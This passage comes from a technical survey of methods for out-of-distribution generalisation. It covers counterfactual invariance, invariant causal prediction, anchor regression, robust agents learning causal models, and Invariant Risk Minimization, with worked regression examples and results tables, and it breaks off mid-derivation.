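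Mouli and Ribeiro illustrate the difference with an image of an upright rod at the centre. The label is whether the rod is upright or flat, so quarter turns change the label but sideways shifts do not. One possible feature is the sum of the pixels in the middle row. Shifting the finished image sideways, with pixels wrapping around at the edges, never changes this sum. The feature also separates the labels if the training data contain no shifts, because a flat rod lies along the middle row while an upright rod only crosses it. But if the upright rod is shifted five pixels sideways before the whole image is given a quarter turn, the rod ends up flat and five pixels above or below the middle row, so the feature misses it.

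Counterfactual invariance always implies ordinary invariance, but ordinary invariance does not always imply counterfactual invariance, as the rod example shows. Mouli and Ribeiro tested this on a similar task, predicting how far a 60 × 60 image had been rotated. A network that was strictly invariant to sideways shifts got 100% of the training images right, but only 75% of images that had been shifted by 20 pixels before the rotation.

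The two conditions coincide if the irrelevant transformations form a normal subgroup of the group that the relevant and irrelevant ones generate together. This means that for every irrelevant transformation h and every g in the larger group, ghg⁻¹ is also irrelevant. Call it h′. Then

gh = h′g,

so applying h before g gives the same result as applying the irrelevant transformation h′ after g. One can move every irrelevant transformation to the end in this way, and ordinary invariance then removes it. The rod fails the condition because a sideways shift before a quarter turn equals a vertical shift after it, and the irrelevant group contains no vertical shifts. Rotations and permutations of the colour channels satisfy it because their order makes no difference.

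The rest of the method assumes this condition. Since the designer doesn't know which groups are irrelevant, the only safe check is to confirm that the condition holds for every way of dividing the list.

### A penalty on less invariant weights

The example of two numbers and a swap shows how the data can choose. An ordinary neuron computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c before applying its activation function. The same expression can be written as

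a(x₁ + x₂) + b(x₁ − x₂) + c,

with w₁ = a + b and w₂ = a − b. This loses nothing, since any w₁ and w₂ correspond to some a and b. But swapping the inputs leaves the sum alone and reverses the sign of the difference, so the neuron is invariant exactly when b = 0.

Suppose a model predicts a(x₁ + x₂) + b(x₁ − x₂) + c, and the training inputs (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6) have labels 3, 7 and 11. The sum x₁ + x₂, with a = 1 and b = c = 0, fits perfectly. But x₁ − x₂ is −1 in every example, so the other two terms cancel when b = c, and a = 1, b = 2, c = 2 also fits perfectly. On the swapped input (2, 1), the sum gives 3 and the other solution gives 7. Both solutions have zero training error, but adding a penalty on nonzero b favors the sum.

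Mouli and Ribeiro sort the weights into subspaces according to which groups they are invariant to. Their penalty is the number of subspaces more invariant than the least invariant one in use, plus the number in use at that lowest level. In the example, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 if the neuron uses b and 0 + 1 = 1 if it uses only a. Training minimises

training loss + λ · penalty.

Removing b therefore saves λ, and the best solution keeps b only if b reduces the training loss by more than λ.

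Suppose the label is the second number and the training set includes (1, 4) and (2, 3). Both pairs add up to 5, but their labels are 4 and 3, so no function of the sum can fit both. The data therefore justify keeping b, and training keeps it if λ is small enough. If the training set contains only the original three pairs, the labels are 2, 4 and 6, which ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½ fits exactly. The penalty then removes b, and the network outputs 2 for (2, 1) instead of the correct 1, because no training example is inconsistent with the incorrect default.

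The same construction works for several groups. A 3 × 3 image filter over three colour channels has 27 weights. If the list contains quarter turns and permutations of the colour channels, 3 dimensions of the weight space are invariant to both, 6 only to the turns, 6 only to the permutations and 12 to neither. The algorithm first finds the weights invariant to every group. It then finds the weights invariant to smaller and smaller sets of groups, each time removing the part already covered by more invariant subspaces. The penalty is 4 for a filter that uses all four subspaces and 1 for a filter that uses only the fully invariant one. The number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of groups, but the construction took less than a minute in every experiment.

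For sequences, every element first goes through the same small network. This lets the invariant layer add up quantities such as x₁² and x₂² as well as the numbers themselves, so it retains more than their sum. Because counting subspaces gives no useful gradient, training uses a smooth approximation of the penalty. Mouli and Ribeiro acknowledge that the penalty depends only on which subspaces are in use, so two sets of weights that use the same subspaces incur the same penalty even when one set is invariant to more swaps.

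To choose λ, they measure accuracy on held-out training data and take the largest λ whose accuracy is within 5% of the best. This requires no shifted data, and it gives up a little accuracy on familiar inputs to get as much invariance as possible.

### Twelve constructed tasks

Eight of Mouli and Ribeiro's tasks use MNIST digits, with 90-degree rotations, vertical flips and permutations of the colour channels as the candidate groups. The network must predict the digit and which relevant transformation was applied to the image. For example, when colour is relevant, the training images are upright digits in various colours, and the network must predict both the digit and its colour. The test images are also rotated and flipped. Four of these tasks use only the digits 3 and 4, which cannot be mistaken for each other after a rotation.

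The other four tasks use sequences of ten integers, and the candidate transformations are all 45 swaps of two positions. The four labels are the sum of all ten numbers, the sum of all but the first, the even positions minus the odd positions, and the length of the opening run of numbers that are at least 20. Reordering never changes the sum of all ten, but it can change the length of the opening run.

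The table gives percent accuracy on the transformed test data. The forced-invariant networks respect every candidate symmetry. For sequences, the table compares a transformer with the best of three permutation-invariant networks.

| Data | Irrelevant transformations | Standard | Forced-invariant | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 3 and 4 | None | 96.1 | 16.0 | 94.5 |
| Digits 3 and 4 | Colour | 15.1 | 50.1 | 94.2 |
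| Digits 3 and 4 | Turns and flips | 54.9 | 32.1 | 95.8 |
| Digits 3 and 4 | All | 49.5 | 97.2 | 94.9 |
| All digits | None | 89.4 | 15.6 | 90.9 |
| All digits | Colour | 4.5 | 47.6 | 88.7 |
| All digits | Turns and flips | 25.9 | 44.4 | 62.7 |
| All digits | All | 11.3 | 68.5 | 65.0 |
| Sequences | None | 100.0 | 23.4 | 95.7 |
| Sequences | Swaps within even or odd positions | 0.9 | 1.0 | 71.9 |
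| Sequences | Swaps not involving the first position | 12.2 | 10.7 | 42.1 |
| Sequences | All swaps | 20.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The penalised network is never more than 4.3 points below the best alternative, and it is 18 to 71 points ahead in the six tasks where only some candidate transformations are relevant. Much of the difference comes from the penalty. On the task with digits 3 and 4 where colour is irrelevant, the same architecture scored only 15.7% without it (λ = 0).

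The weaker results have different causes. When turns are irrelevant and all ten digits appear, any network will struggle to tell 6 from 9, which probably limits every method in those rows. Results on the two mixed sequence tasks were unstable, with 95% confidence intervals of 71.9% ± 27 points and 42.1% ± 19 points. The rule for choosing λ may also have worked poorly on the second of these tasks, where it selected λ = 10 even though λ = 0 averaged 80.4%. However, the λ = 0 results varied so widely between runs that this comparison is weak evidence.

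These are good results for a method trained without any examples altered by the irrelevant transformations. But Mouli and Ribeiro designed the tasks to satisfy the theory's assumptions. They put every transformation in the test data on the list, ensured that the normal-subgroup condition held, and generated training data in which the irrelevant transformations never varied. The experiments therefore show that the method can find the right symmetries when its assumptions hold, but they don't show how often real datasets meet those assumptions.

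A follow-up, *Asymmetry Learning for Counterfactually-Invariant Classification in OOD Tasks* (Mouli and Ribeiro, 2022), replaces the list of groups with a list of equivalence relations. An equivalence relation sorts inputs into classes, for instance by grouping pictures that differ only by a rotation, and a symmetry transformation moves an input within its class. The method searches for the simplest causal model that connects the label to the symmetry transformations associated with changes in it. The classifier is then sensitive only to those transformations. Under certain identifiability conditions, the search finds a classifier that is as accurate out of distribution as in distribution. Mouli and Ribeiro demonstrate the method on two physics tasks.

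Physicists may be interested in the broken symmetries themselves. *Discovering Symmetry Breaking in Physical Systems with Relaxed Group Convolution* uses a relaxed group convolution that stays as equivariant as the data allow. Researchers can use the symmetries it doesn't preserve to locate the asymmetry in a system, such as the change in a crystal's structure at a phase transition.

### Attributes that are hard to edit

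All these methods need transformations that a computer can apply, which rules out many attributes of text. Nobody has a formula that turns a positive review into the negative review the same customer would have written. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, consider a designer who knows that an attribute Z, such as the sentiment of a review, should not affect the prediction, but who cannot edit it reliably. Write X(z) for the text that would have existed if Z had been z and all else had stayed the same. Counterfactual invariance to Z means that the predictor f gives the same output for every version of the text:

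f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), whichever values z and z′ take.

Nobody observes both versions of a review, so this condition cannot be checked directly. Veitch and colleagues prove that it has consequences that can be checked in ordinary data if the dataset records Z or a stand-in for it, such as a star rating in place of sentiment. These consequences depend on the direction of causation.

Suppose first that the label causes the input. A film critic decides on a rating Y and then writes a review X to explain it, and Z is the genre. A counterfactually invariant predictor must then satisfy

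f(X) independent of Z, given Y.

Among films with the same rating, the predictions should have the same distribution in every genre, though their overall distribution can differ between genres. If 80% of romances and 40% of horror films have good ratings, a perfect predictor will give romances higher scores on average, and forcing the averages to be equal would make it less accurate.

Now suppose that the input causes the label. Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful after reading it, so the text X causes the votes Y. Let Z be sentiment, and suppose that a hidden confounder links it to the votes. For example, people who review books may be more cheerful than people who review clothes, and readers of book reviews may vote more generously. The condition is then

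f(X) independent of Z.

Selection can instead create the link between Y and Z, for example if the dataset includes only products with many reviews. Then the right condition is again independence given Y, as long as the association between Y and Z is purely spurious. "Purely spurious" means that Z and the part of the text it doesn't influence together contain all the information in the text that helps predict Y.

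The two independence conditions are generally incompatible, so a designer who is wrong about the causal direction may impose the wrong one. Even the right condition is necessary but not sufficient for invariance, because it concerns the distribution of predictions and not individual examples. A predictor could satisfy the condition and still change its answer on many reviews when their sentiment changed, if the increases and decreases cancelled out.

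Veitch and colleagues turn each condition into a training penalty that measures the distance between the distributions of predictions for different values of Z, either overall or separately for each label. They tested both penalties on the 2018 language model BERT, using Amazon clothing reviews. In one experiment, they altered common words such as "the" so that the spelling carried information about Z. In theory, the penalty that compares predictions within each label should work better here, because the label caused the text. With that penalty, switching the spelling changed as few as 1.4% of predicted labels, compared with at least 2.8% with the other.

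The results on natural text are stronger evidence because the attribute was sentiment, not a made-up spelling. In the training data, helpfulness and positive sentiment agreed in 30% of reviews. When they agreed in 80% of the test reviews, BERT without a penalty did worse than chance, and the penalty that matched the causal direction made accuracy much more stable. This penalty lowered accuracy somewhat on data like the training data, as expected of a network that no longer uses the spurious correlation. In a task where the label caused the text, the wrong penalty made the network more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was without one.

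Their theorem on distribution shift covers environments that share the same causal structure and overall distribution of labels but differ in the confounder or the selection. Under some further conditions, the invariant predictor with the lowest error in the training environment also has the lowest error of any invariant predictor in the new environment. If there is confounding and the text causes the label, one condition is that the confounder's effect on the label simply adds to the text's effect. Otherwise the text could relate to the label differently in each environment.

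A predictor that is not invariant can outperform the best invariant predictor, even when they are compared on worst-case performance. For example, enthusiastic customers may write longer, more detailed reviews, which are more helpful. A predictor of helpfulness that is invariant to sentiment has to ignore the extra detail, although it would be useful in every environment. Veitch and colleagues also assume that the part of the text unaffected by Z is statistically independent of Z. When it isn't, their penalties discard more information than necessary.

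### Transformations that preserve the causes

Wang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations*, return to transformations that a computer can apply, and ask how many of them are enough to guarantee good predictions in every environment. They assume that

Y = m(g(X), η),

where g(X) is the causal feature, such as the shape of the animal, and η is noise that is independent of g(X). The functions m and g and the distribution of η are the same everywhere, but the distribution of X can change in any way. A transformation T is a causal invariant transformation if g(T(x)) = g(x) for every x. It need not have an inverse, so these transformations need not form a group.

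If g were known, the solution would be simple. Wang and colleagues prove that the best predictor based on g(X) in a single environment also has the smallest worst-case error over all the environments that their model allows. When g is unknown, they show that one can find such a predictor by minimising

the largest value, over all causal invariant T, of the average loss(f(T(X)), Y).

The regression in which A causes Y and Y causes B shows why this works. There g(X) is A, and adding any constant t to B is a causal invariant transformation. ERM put weights of 0.2 on A and 0.8 on B, with an error of 0.2. After the transformation, the error of those weights is 0.2 + 0.64t², which grows without limit as t does. The same happens with any non-zero weight on B, so the worst-case error is finite only if B gets no weight. The best remaining predictor uses A alone, and finding it required data from only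 one environment.

A designer can use a subset of the transformations, as long as applying its members one after another can link any two inputs with the same causal feature g(X). A function whose output doesn't change under any of these transformations must give both inputs the same output, so it can depend only on g(X). Wang and colleagues call such a subset causal essential. They penalise differences between the network's outputs on original and transformed images. The transformations come from prior knowledge or from CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate images from the style of one environment to that of another. Wang and colleagues report improvements on two standard image benchmarks, even with only a few transformations.

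The theorem is of limited use because a causal essential set has to be able to change every spurious feature. For the cows and camels, the set would need edits that replace the background, and knowing which edits leave the label unchanged is close to knowing the causal feature. It is also easy to choose a transformation that changes the label. Wang and colleagues give the shape of an MNIST digit as an example of a causal feature that survives rotation, but rotation can turn a 6 into a 9. Unlike Mouli and Ribeiro's method, theirs has no step that uses the training data to rule out a bad transformation.

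### Learning how transformations act on a representation

An invariant representation discards the irrelevant factors, which is a drawback if a later task needs them. Symmetry-based disentanglement keeps every factor but stores each one separately. Irina Higgins and colleagues proposed the definition in 2018. Suppose that the symmetries of a scene split into independent groups G₁, …, Gₙ, such as moving an object, turning it and changing its hue. The representation is disentangled if it splits into corresponding parts, Φ(x) = (z₁, …, zₙ), and

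Φ(gx) = (g₁z₁, …, gₙzₙ) for every g = (g₁, …, gₙ).

Moving the object then changes only the part of the representation that encodes position, and a classifier that needs only shape can ignore the other parts. This is a form of equivariance, but the network learns how the transformations act on its representation instead of having the action built into its weights. Hugo Caselles-Dupré and colleagues argued in 2019 that learning such a representation requires observing how actions change the scene, not just still images.

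Such a representation ought to help when a shift combines familiar factors in new ways. A network trained on red squares, red circles and blue circles could in principle represent a blue square by combining parts it has already learned. Loek Tonnaer, Mike Holenderski and Vlado Menkovski tested this in 2023 by leaving some combinations of factors out of the training data. They compared a symmetry-based model with ordinary variational autoencoders, which compress images into a few numbers and reconstruct the images from them. Both kinds of model performed poorly when the missing combinations were harder, and the symmetry-based model had no obvious advantage.

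The failure may lie partly in turning the representation back into an image. Tonnaer and colleagues found that the symmetry-based model's encoder could still place unseen combinations roughly where the group structure implies, even when the full model assigned those images a very low likelihood. In an earlier study of ordinary disentanglement, Milton Montero and colleagues (2021) gave networks the true factors directly, and the networks still could not reliably generate images of the missing combinations. A classifier doesn't need to generate images, so it might benefit more than these tests suggest, but that would need to be tested separately.

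## Choosing variables whose relation to the outcome is stable

The methods above need somebody to list transformations, or at least to name an attribute that should not matter. Many datasets come with neither but record the environment of each example. Patient records, for instance, may include the hospital, although nobody knows a transformation that turns one hospital's patients into another's. If the inputs are already meaningful variables, such as age and blood pressure, one can look for a subset whose relation to the outcome is the same in every hospital.

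### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into an algorithm called invariant causal prediction (ICP). ICP uses the stability of causal mechanisms in reverse: if the distribution of Y given some set of variables changes between environments, that set cannot be the set of direct causes. The algorithm has three steps:

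1. For every subset S of the variables, including the empty set, test whether a regression of Y on S has the same residuals in every environment. A residual is the difference between the actual and the predicted value of Y.
2. Keep the subsets that pass.
3. Return the variables that belong to all of them.

Peters and colleagues propose two tests. The faster one fits a single linear regression to the pooled data, then compares the residuals across environments, using a t-test for their means and an F-test for their variances. The slower one fits the regression to all but one environment and checks its predictions on the one left out.

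In the earlier regression, A causes Y and Y causes B, with noise of variance 1 in Y. If the variance of A rises from 1 to 4 between two environments and the variance of the noise in B rises from 0.25 to 4, the residual variance stays at 1 when the regression uses A alone. It rises from 0.22 to 2.22 with B alone, from 0.2 to 0.8 with both variables, and from 2 to 5 with neither. Given enough data, only {A} passes, so ICP returns A. If the variance of A had stayed at 1, the variance of Y would have been 2 in both environments, and the empty set would have passed too. The empty set and {A} have no member in common, so ICP would have returned nothing.

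Several sets of variables often pass the invariance test, even when the environments are very different. Patel (2026) proves in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* that, under two conditions on the environments, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the direct causes of Y and nothing that Y influences. For example, a set that contains an indirect cause as well as all the direct causes can still be invariant. Intersecting the invariant sets removes the indirect cause.

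Let S* be the set of direct causes and Ŝ the set that ICP returns. If each test wrongly rejects an invariant set with probability at most α, then

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof is that S* passes its test with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever it passes, the intersection can contain only members of S*. Errors in the other tests don't affect this guarantee, so there is no need to correct for the number of subsets. Peters and colleagues also give confidence intervals for the causal coefficients, with coverage of at least 1 − 2α.

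Invariant causal prediction (ICP) only guarantees a limit on how often it selects variables that are not causes, so selecting no variables always satisfies the guarantee. In simulations of 100 settings, Peters and colleagues found that ICP kept its rate of false selections at or below the 5% target, while every competing method had a rate of 40% or more in some settings. ICP was the best method for recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 settings, while a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise was best in 54.

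ICP can find all the causes of Y only if the environments differ enough. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, it is enough to intervene on each variable except Y separately, one per environment. A single additional environment can also be enough if it changes the noise of all these variables at once. With less variation, ICP can easily return the empty set, as Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*.

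The basic method assumes that Y is a linear function of its direct causes plus noise, and that the noise is independent of those causes and has the same distribution in every environment. These assumptions generally rule out hidden confounders and environments that act on Y directly. Peters and colleagues describe extensions to nonlinear models and some kinds of confounding, but the tests become harder to carry out. The division into environments also must not depend on Y. For example, one could split patients by year of admission, but not by length of hospital stay if the outcome affects it.

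### The cost of the search

With p variables there are 2^p subsets, about a million for 20 variables and more than 10³⁰ for 100. The search can stop if the empty set passes, because the answer is then certain to be empty. Otherwise, one can limit the size of the subsets or first discard most variables with an ordinary regression method. For data on 6,170 yeast genes, Peters and colleagues preselected ten candidate causes per target gene and tried subsets of at most three, which leaves 176 subsets. But the guarantee can fail if the preselection drops a true cause.

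No algorithm is likely to avoid the difficulty in general. Gu and colleagues consider a simpler problem with two environments, a linear model and exactly known variances and covariances. They prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some non-empty set of variables has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both environments. Unless P = NP, every algorithm for this problem therefore takes more than polynomial time on some inputs. The result holds even when the data identify the causal coefficients uniquely. By contrast, ordinary least squares only requires solving a system of linear equations.

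Progress on typical problems is still possible even though the worst case is hard. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) uses a 0 or 1 to encode whether each variable is selected. Its branch-and-bound search discards whole families of subsets without testing each one, and bounds how far the best solution found could be from the optimum. In the paper's experiments, the method detected more true causes than ICP while keeping the rate of false discoveries under control.

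### When the noise in the outcome changes

A three-variable example from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, shows how much ICP depends on the noise assumption. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

X₁ := noise of variance σ²,

Y := X₁ + noise of variance σ²,

X₂ := Y + noise of variance 1.

All the noise has mean zero, and σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Regressing Y on X₁ alone always gives a coefficient of 1. Regressing on X₂ alone gives 2σ²/(2σ² + 1), and regressing on both gives 1/(σ² + 1) for X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) for X₂. The coefficient of X₂ rises with σ² because Y varies more while the noise in X₂ stays the same, which makes X₂ a relatively better measurement of Y.

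| Variables used | Coefficients, σ² = 10 | Coefficients, σ² = 20 | Residual variance, σ² = 10 | Residual variance, σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | 20 | 40 |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091, 0.909 | 0.048, 0.952 | 0.909 | 0.952 |

The right answer is X₁, the only variable or pair of variables with stable coefficients. But the residuals from regressing Y on X₁ are the noise in Y, and the variance of that noise doubles, so the residual test rejects X₁. With unlimited data, the test also rejects every other set, so ICP identifies no causes.

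With limited data, the result can be worse. The residual variances differ between the environments by only about 2.5% for {X₂} and about 5% for {X₁, X₂}. With 1,000 examples per environment, the F-test would usually miss both differences. ICP would then reject {X₁}, accept {X₂} and {X₁, X₂}, and return X₂, which is an effect of Y. The 1 − α guarantee doesn't apply here because its noise assumption is false. Zhang and colleagues note more generally that tests on residuals can miss changes in the coefficients. Their own criterion compares the coefficients directly, but it also requires constant residual variance, so it would reject X₁ here too.

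Arjovsky and colleagues therefore weaken the requirement by allowing the variance of the noise in Y to change within a finite range, as long as the average of Y given its direct causes stays the same. X₁ then meets this requirement, but so does the empty set, because the average of Y is 0 in both environments. The intersection of the sets that meet it would be empty, so Invariant Risk Minimization looks for a single invariant predictor with low error instead.

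### The smallest worst-case error

The usual argument for predicting from causal variables, even when accuracy is the only goal, is a minimax guarantee that the causal coefficients have the smallest worst-case error if the inputs can change in any way at all.

Write Y = β·X + ε, where β holds the causal coefficients (zero for variables that are not direct causes) and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Interventions on the inputs leave β and the distribution of ε unchanged. A predictor that uses β has the residual ε, so its mean squared error is σ² under every intervention. Now take any other coefficients b, and consider an intervention that fixes all the inputs at a value x. The error is

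((β − b)·x)² + σ².

Setting x = t(β − b) makes the first term t²|β − b|⁴, which grows without limit as t increases, so every b other than β has an infinite worst-case error. The argument holds even if a hidden confounder links X and ε, provided the interventions don't change the confounder.

Real shifts are rarely unlimited in size, and a guarantee against unlimited shifts can greatly increase error. In the three-variable example with σ² = 10, the causal predictor, which uses only X₁, has an error of 10, eleven times the error of 0.909 from using X₁ and X₂ together. The causal predictor can also do worse in a new environment. Pooling equal amounts of data from the two environments gives weights of 1/16 on X₁ and 15/16 on X₂. In a third environment with σ² = 15, these weights have an error of 0.94, against 15 for the causal predictor. If something also adds a constant t to X₂, the error of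 the pooled weights rises by (15/16)²t², and the causal predictor becomes better only once t exceeds 4, which is four standard deviations of the noise in X₂.

Gu and colleagues make the same point about cows and camels. Suppose 95% of the animals stand on the expected background in one environment and 70% in another. An invariant predictor cannot use the background because the relation between background and label varies. But the background could still improve predictions in any new environment where more than 50% of the animals stand on the expected one.

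### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, propose a compromise for shifts of limited size. An anchor is a recorded variable that nothing else in the system influences, such as the environment of each example. With environments as the anchor, the method chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σ (residual)² + (γ − 1) · Σ nₑ · (mean residual in environment e)².

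The first sum runs over the examples and the second over the environments, with nₑ examples in environment e. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares. A larger γ increases the penalty on predictions that are systematically too high in one environment and too low in another.

In one of their examples, the anchor A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, H is a hidden confounder, and

X := A + H + noise, Y := X + 2H + noise,

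where H and both noises have variance 1. The causal coefficient is 1. A predictor bX has the residual

(1 − b)A + (3 − b)H + (1 − b)·(noise in X) + (noise in Y).

Only the first term has a mean that differs between the environments, so anchor regression minimises

(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + γ(1 − b)²,

and the solution is b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). This is 1.67 for ordinary least squares and approaches the causal value of 1 as γ grows. If a new environment replaces A with a constant t, the error is the same expression with t² in place of γ. Anchor regression therefore minimises the worst-case error over all shifts with t² ≤ γ. The errors below follow from this formula.

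| Predictor | b | t = 0 | t = 1, as in training | t = 1.8 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, γ = 1 | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| Causal coefficient, γ → ∞ | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove the general version for linear models. Anchor regression minimises the worst-case error over shifts in the same directions as those between the training environments, but up to √γ times as large. This holds even if the anchor influences Y or the hidden confounder directly, although the estimate may then not approach the causal coefficient as γ grows.

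The causal coefficients do not protect against a shift in a hidden confounder. In the same example, adding t to H adds (3 − b)²t² to the error, which is 4t² for the causal coefficient and 1.78t² for least squares. The causal predictor was already less accurate on the training distribution, so its error is larger than that of least squares for every t.

Anchor regression also can't detect shifts that leave the means unchanged, because its penalty depends only on means. In Arjovsky and colleagues' example, every variable has mean zero in both environments and only the variances change. The penalty is then zero for all coefficients, so anchor regression gives the same estimate as least squares however large γ is.

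Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, tested the method on 400,000 intensive-care patients from nine databases on three continents. They used both the linear method and a version based on decision trees, which has no comparable guarantee. When they predicted patients' levels of creatinine, a marker of kidney function, setting γ above 1 reduced the squared error by about 1% for several unseen databases and by about 3% for the most dissimilar one, from a children's hospital in China. For some databases, a model trained only on local patients would have needed about twice as many patients to match the improvement.

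The gains also depend on choosing a good γ, which Londschien and colleagues found difficult. When they chose it by leaving out one training database at a time, they usually got a value between 1 and 4, which was too small for the most unusual hospitals. Contrary to the theory, the amount of noise differed between databases, by much more than anchor regression reduced the error. The study is decent evidence that the penalty can help under real shifts, but the effect is modest.

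### Does adapting to shifts require a causal model?

The minimax guarantee shows that causal knowledge is enough for one kind of robustness. Conversely, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of shifts must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data.

In this setting, an agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a utility. For a classifier, the decision is the predicted label and the utility is the negative of the loss. The agent receives a description of the shift and must respond without retraining. Its regret is the best possible expected utility minus the expected utility it achieves. The shifts are local interventions and mixtures of them. A local intervention changes the value of a variable by a fixed rule that does not depend on the other variables,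 such as "set it to 0" or "add 3". A mixture chooses at random between several local interventions.

If the agent's decisions are optimal under all such mixtures, then the decisions determine the whole causal graph, and all the probabilities in it, for every variable that influences the utility. The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine the utility. This is true of most prediction tasks but not of a robot moving through a room.
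- The best decision depends on the distribution of the variables, so that there is something to adapt to.
- The variables include all common causes, although the agent need not observe them, and each has finitely many values.
- The parameters are not among a set of exceptions with measure zero. An example of an exception is a variable that only changes the variance of another when the utility depends only on its mean.

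The proof recovers probabilities from the points at which the agent's guess changes. Suppose the agent must guess whether Y is 0 or 1 without seeing any inputs, and p is the unknown probability that Y = 1 when X is set to 1. Consider a shift that sets X to 1 with probability q and otherwise sets Y to 0. Then Y = 1 with probability qp, and the best guess switches from 0 to 1 when qp passes ½. If the agent switches at q = 0.625, p must be 0.8. (If p is below ½, the shift can set Y to 1 instead of 0.) Repeating this with X set to 0 shows whether X affects Y.

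An agent with a small regret δ reveals an approximate causal model. The errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the model may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove that an approximate causal model is enough to achieve low regret. A follow-up paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) extends the theorem to agents whose decisions do affect the environment.

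Here, "learned a causal model" means that someone who could observe the agent's decisions under all these shifts could reconstruct the model from them. The theorem does not show that a network stores the model in a recognisable form or reasons with it. It also assumes robustness to interventions on every relevant variable, including hidden ones, which is a very demanding condition. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts would still require some causal knowledge, but the theorem doesn't establish how much.

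The theorem does not apply to the invariant predictors above. In the three-variable example, the predictor that uses only X₁ has a finite worst-case error, but its regret is about 9 when σ² = 10, because a predictor that also used X₂ would have an error of 0.909 instead of 10. To get low regret everywhere, an agent would have to change its weight on X₂ whenever the environment changed, which requires knowing how Y produces X₂, whereas an agent can ignore X₂ without knowing this.

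The theorem also implies a limit on what an agent can learn from its training data. If the label causes the features and the agent must adapt to interventions on either, it has to know the direction of causation. Data from a single environment is generally not enough to determine this, as with the storks and the birth rate, so no training method can guarantee this kind of adaptation from such data without further assumptions. Even unlabelled examples from other environments can help, because an intervention on the label changes the distribution of the features only if the label influences them.

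## Invariant Risk Minimization: one classifier for every environment

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) selects a subset of variables such as age and blood pressure, which mean the same thing for every patient. This doesn't work for pixels, because the same pixel may show a cow's flank in one photograph and grass in the next, so no fixed subset of pixels contains the animal and leaves out the background. Searching all the subsets would also be impossible, since even a 14 × 14 image with two colour channels has 392 inputs and therefore 2³⁹² subsets, or about 10¹¹⁸.

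Variable selection can fail even with only two variables if the dataset records mixtures of them. In the three-variable example, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, only X₁ has a stable relation to Y. Suppose the dataset records U = X₁ + X₂ and V = X₁ − X₂ instead of X₁ and X₂. When the noise variance σ² rises from 10 to 20, the coefficient in a regression on U alone changes from 0.588 to 0.594, and the coefficient on V alone changes from −0.909 to −0.952. In a regression on both, the coefficient of V changes from −0.409 to −0.452. No subset that contains U or V is stable, although the stable variable X₁ can be computed exactly as ½(U + V).

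Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM), in which the network learns a representation Φ that determines which combinations of pixels to use. The method assumes that causal relations hold between the things photographed, not between pixels. Training requires a record of which environment each example came from, which many datasets no longer include. For example, the people who assembled MNIST deliberately shuffled digits from different writers together, which discarded information about which features vary between writers.

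### The objective

Let Rₑ(f) be the average loss of a predictor f in environment e, and let w∘Φ be the predictor that applies a classifier w to the representation Φ. The IRM objective is to choose Φ and w to

minimise Σ Rₑ(w∘Φ), summed over the training environments,

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w.

Suppose 80% of cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another, and camels stand on sand at the same rates. If the representation Φ keeps only the background, the best classifier assigns a green picture an 80% probability of showing a cow in the first country and 90% in the second. Both classifiers make the same decisions, but their probabilities differ, so no single classifier has the lowest loss in both countries. If Φ keeps the shape of the animal, the same probabilities should be best in both.

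For squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, the constraint is equivalent to requiring that

E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is the same in every environment,

for every value h that occurs in all of them. This concerns only the average of Y, so X₁ satisfies it in the three-variable example, even though the noise in Y changes.

Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, minimising the largest error in any training environment is equivalent to minimising a weighted average of the environments' errors, which is ERM with different weights. In the three-variable example, minimising any such average gives X₂ a coefficient between 0.91 and 0.95, so reweighting doesn't remove the spurious variable.

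The IRM objective is hard to optimise because each constraint contains its own minimisation. Checking one representation would mean training the best classifier for it separately in every environment, and the representation changes at every training step.

### From a constraint to a gradient

Arjovsky and colleagues derive a practical version, called IRMv1, by first replacing the constraint with a penalty. Training then minimises

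Σ [Rₑ(w∘Φ) + λ · D(w, Φ, e)],

where D measures how far w is from being optimal in environment e, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The remaining problem is to choose D.

With squared error and a linear classifier, the optimal classifier in environment e has a formula:

wₑ = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[ΦY].

The obvious choice for D is the squared distance |w − wₑ|², but it behaves badly. In the three-variable example, let Φ(x) = (x₁, c·x₂), where c controls how much of the spurious variable gets through, and let w = (1, 0), which uses x₁ alone. The right answer is c = 0. For any other c, the optimal classifier is

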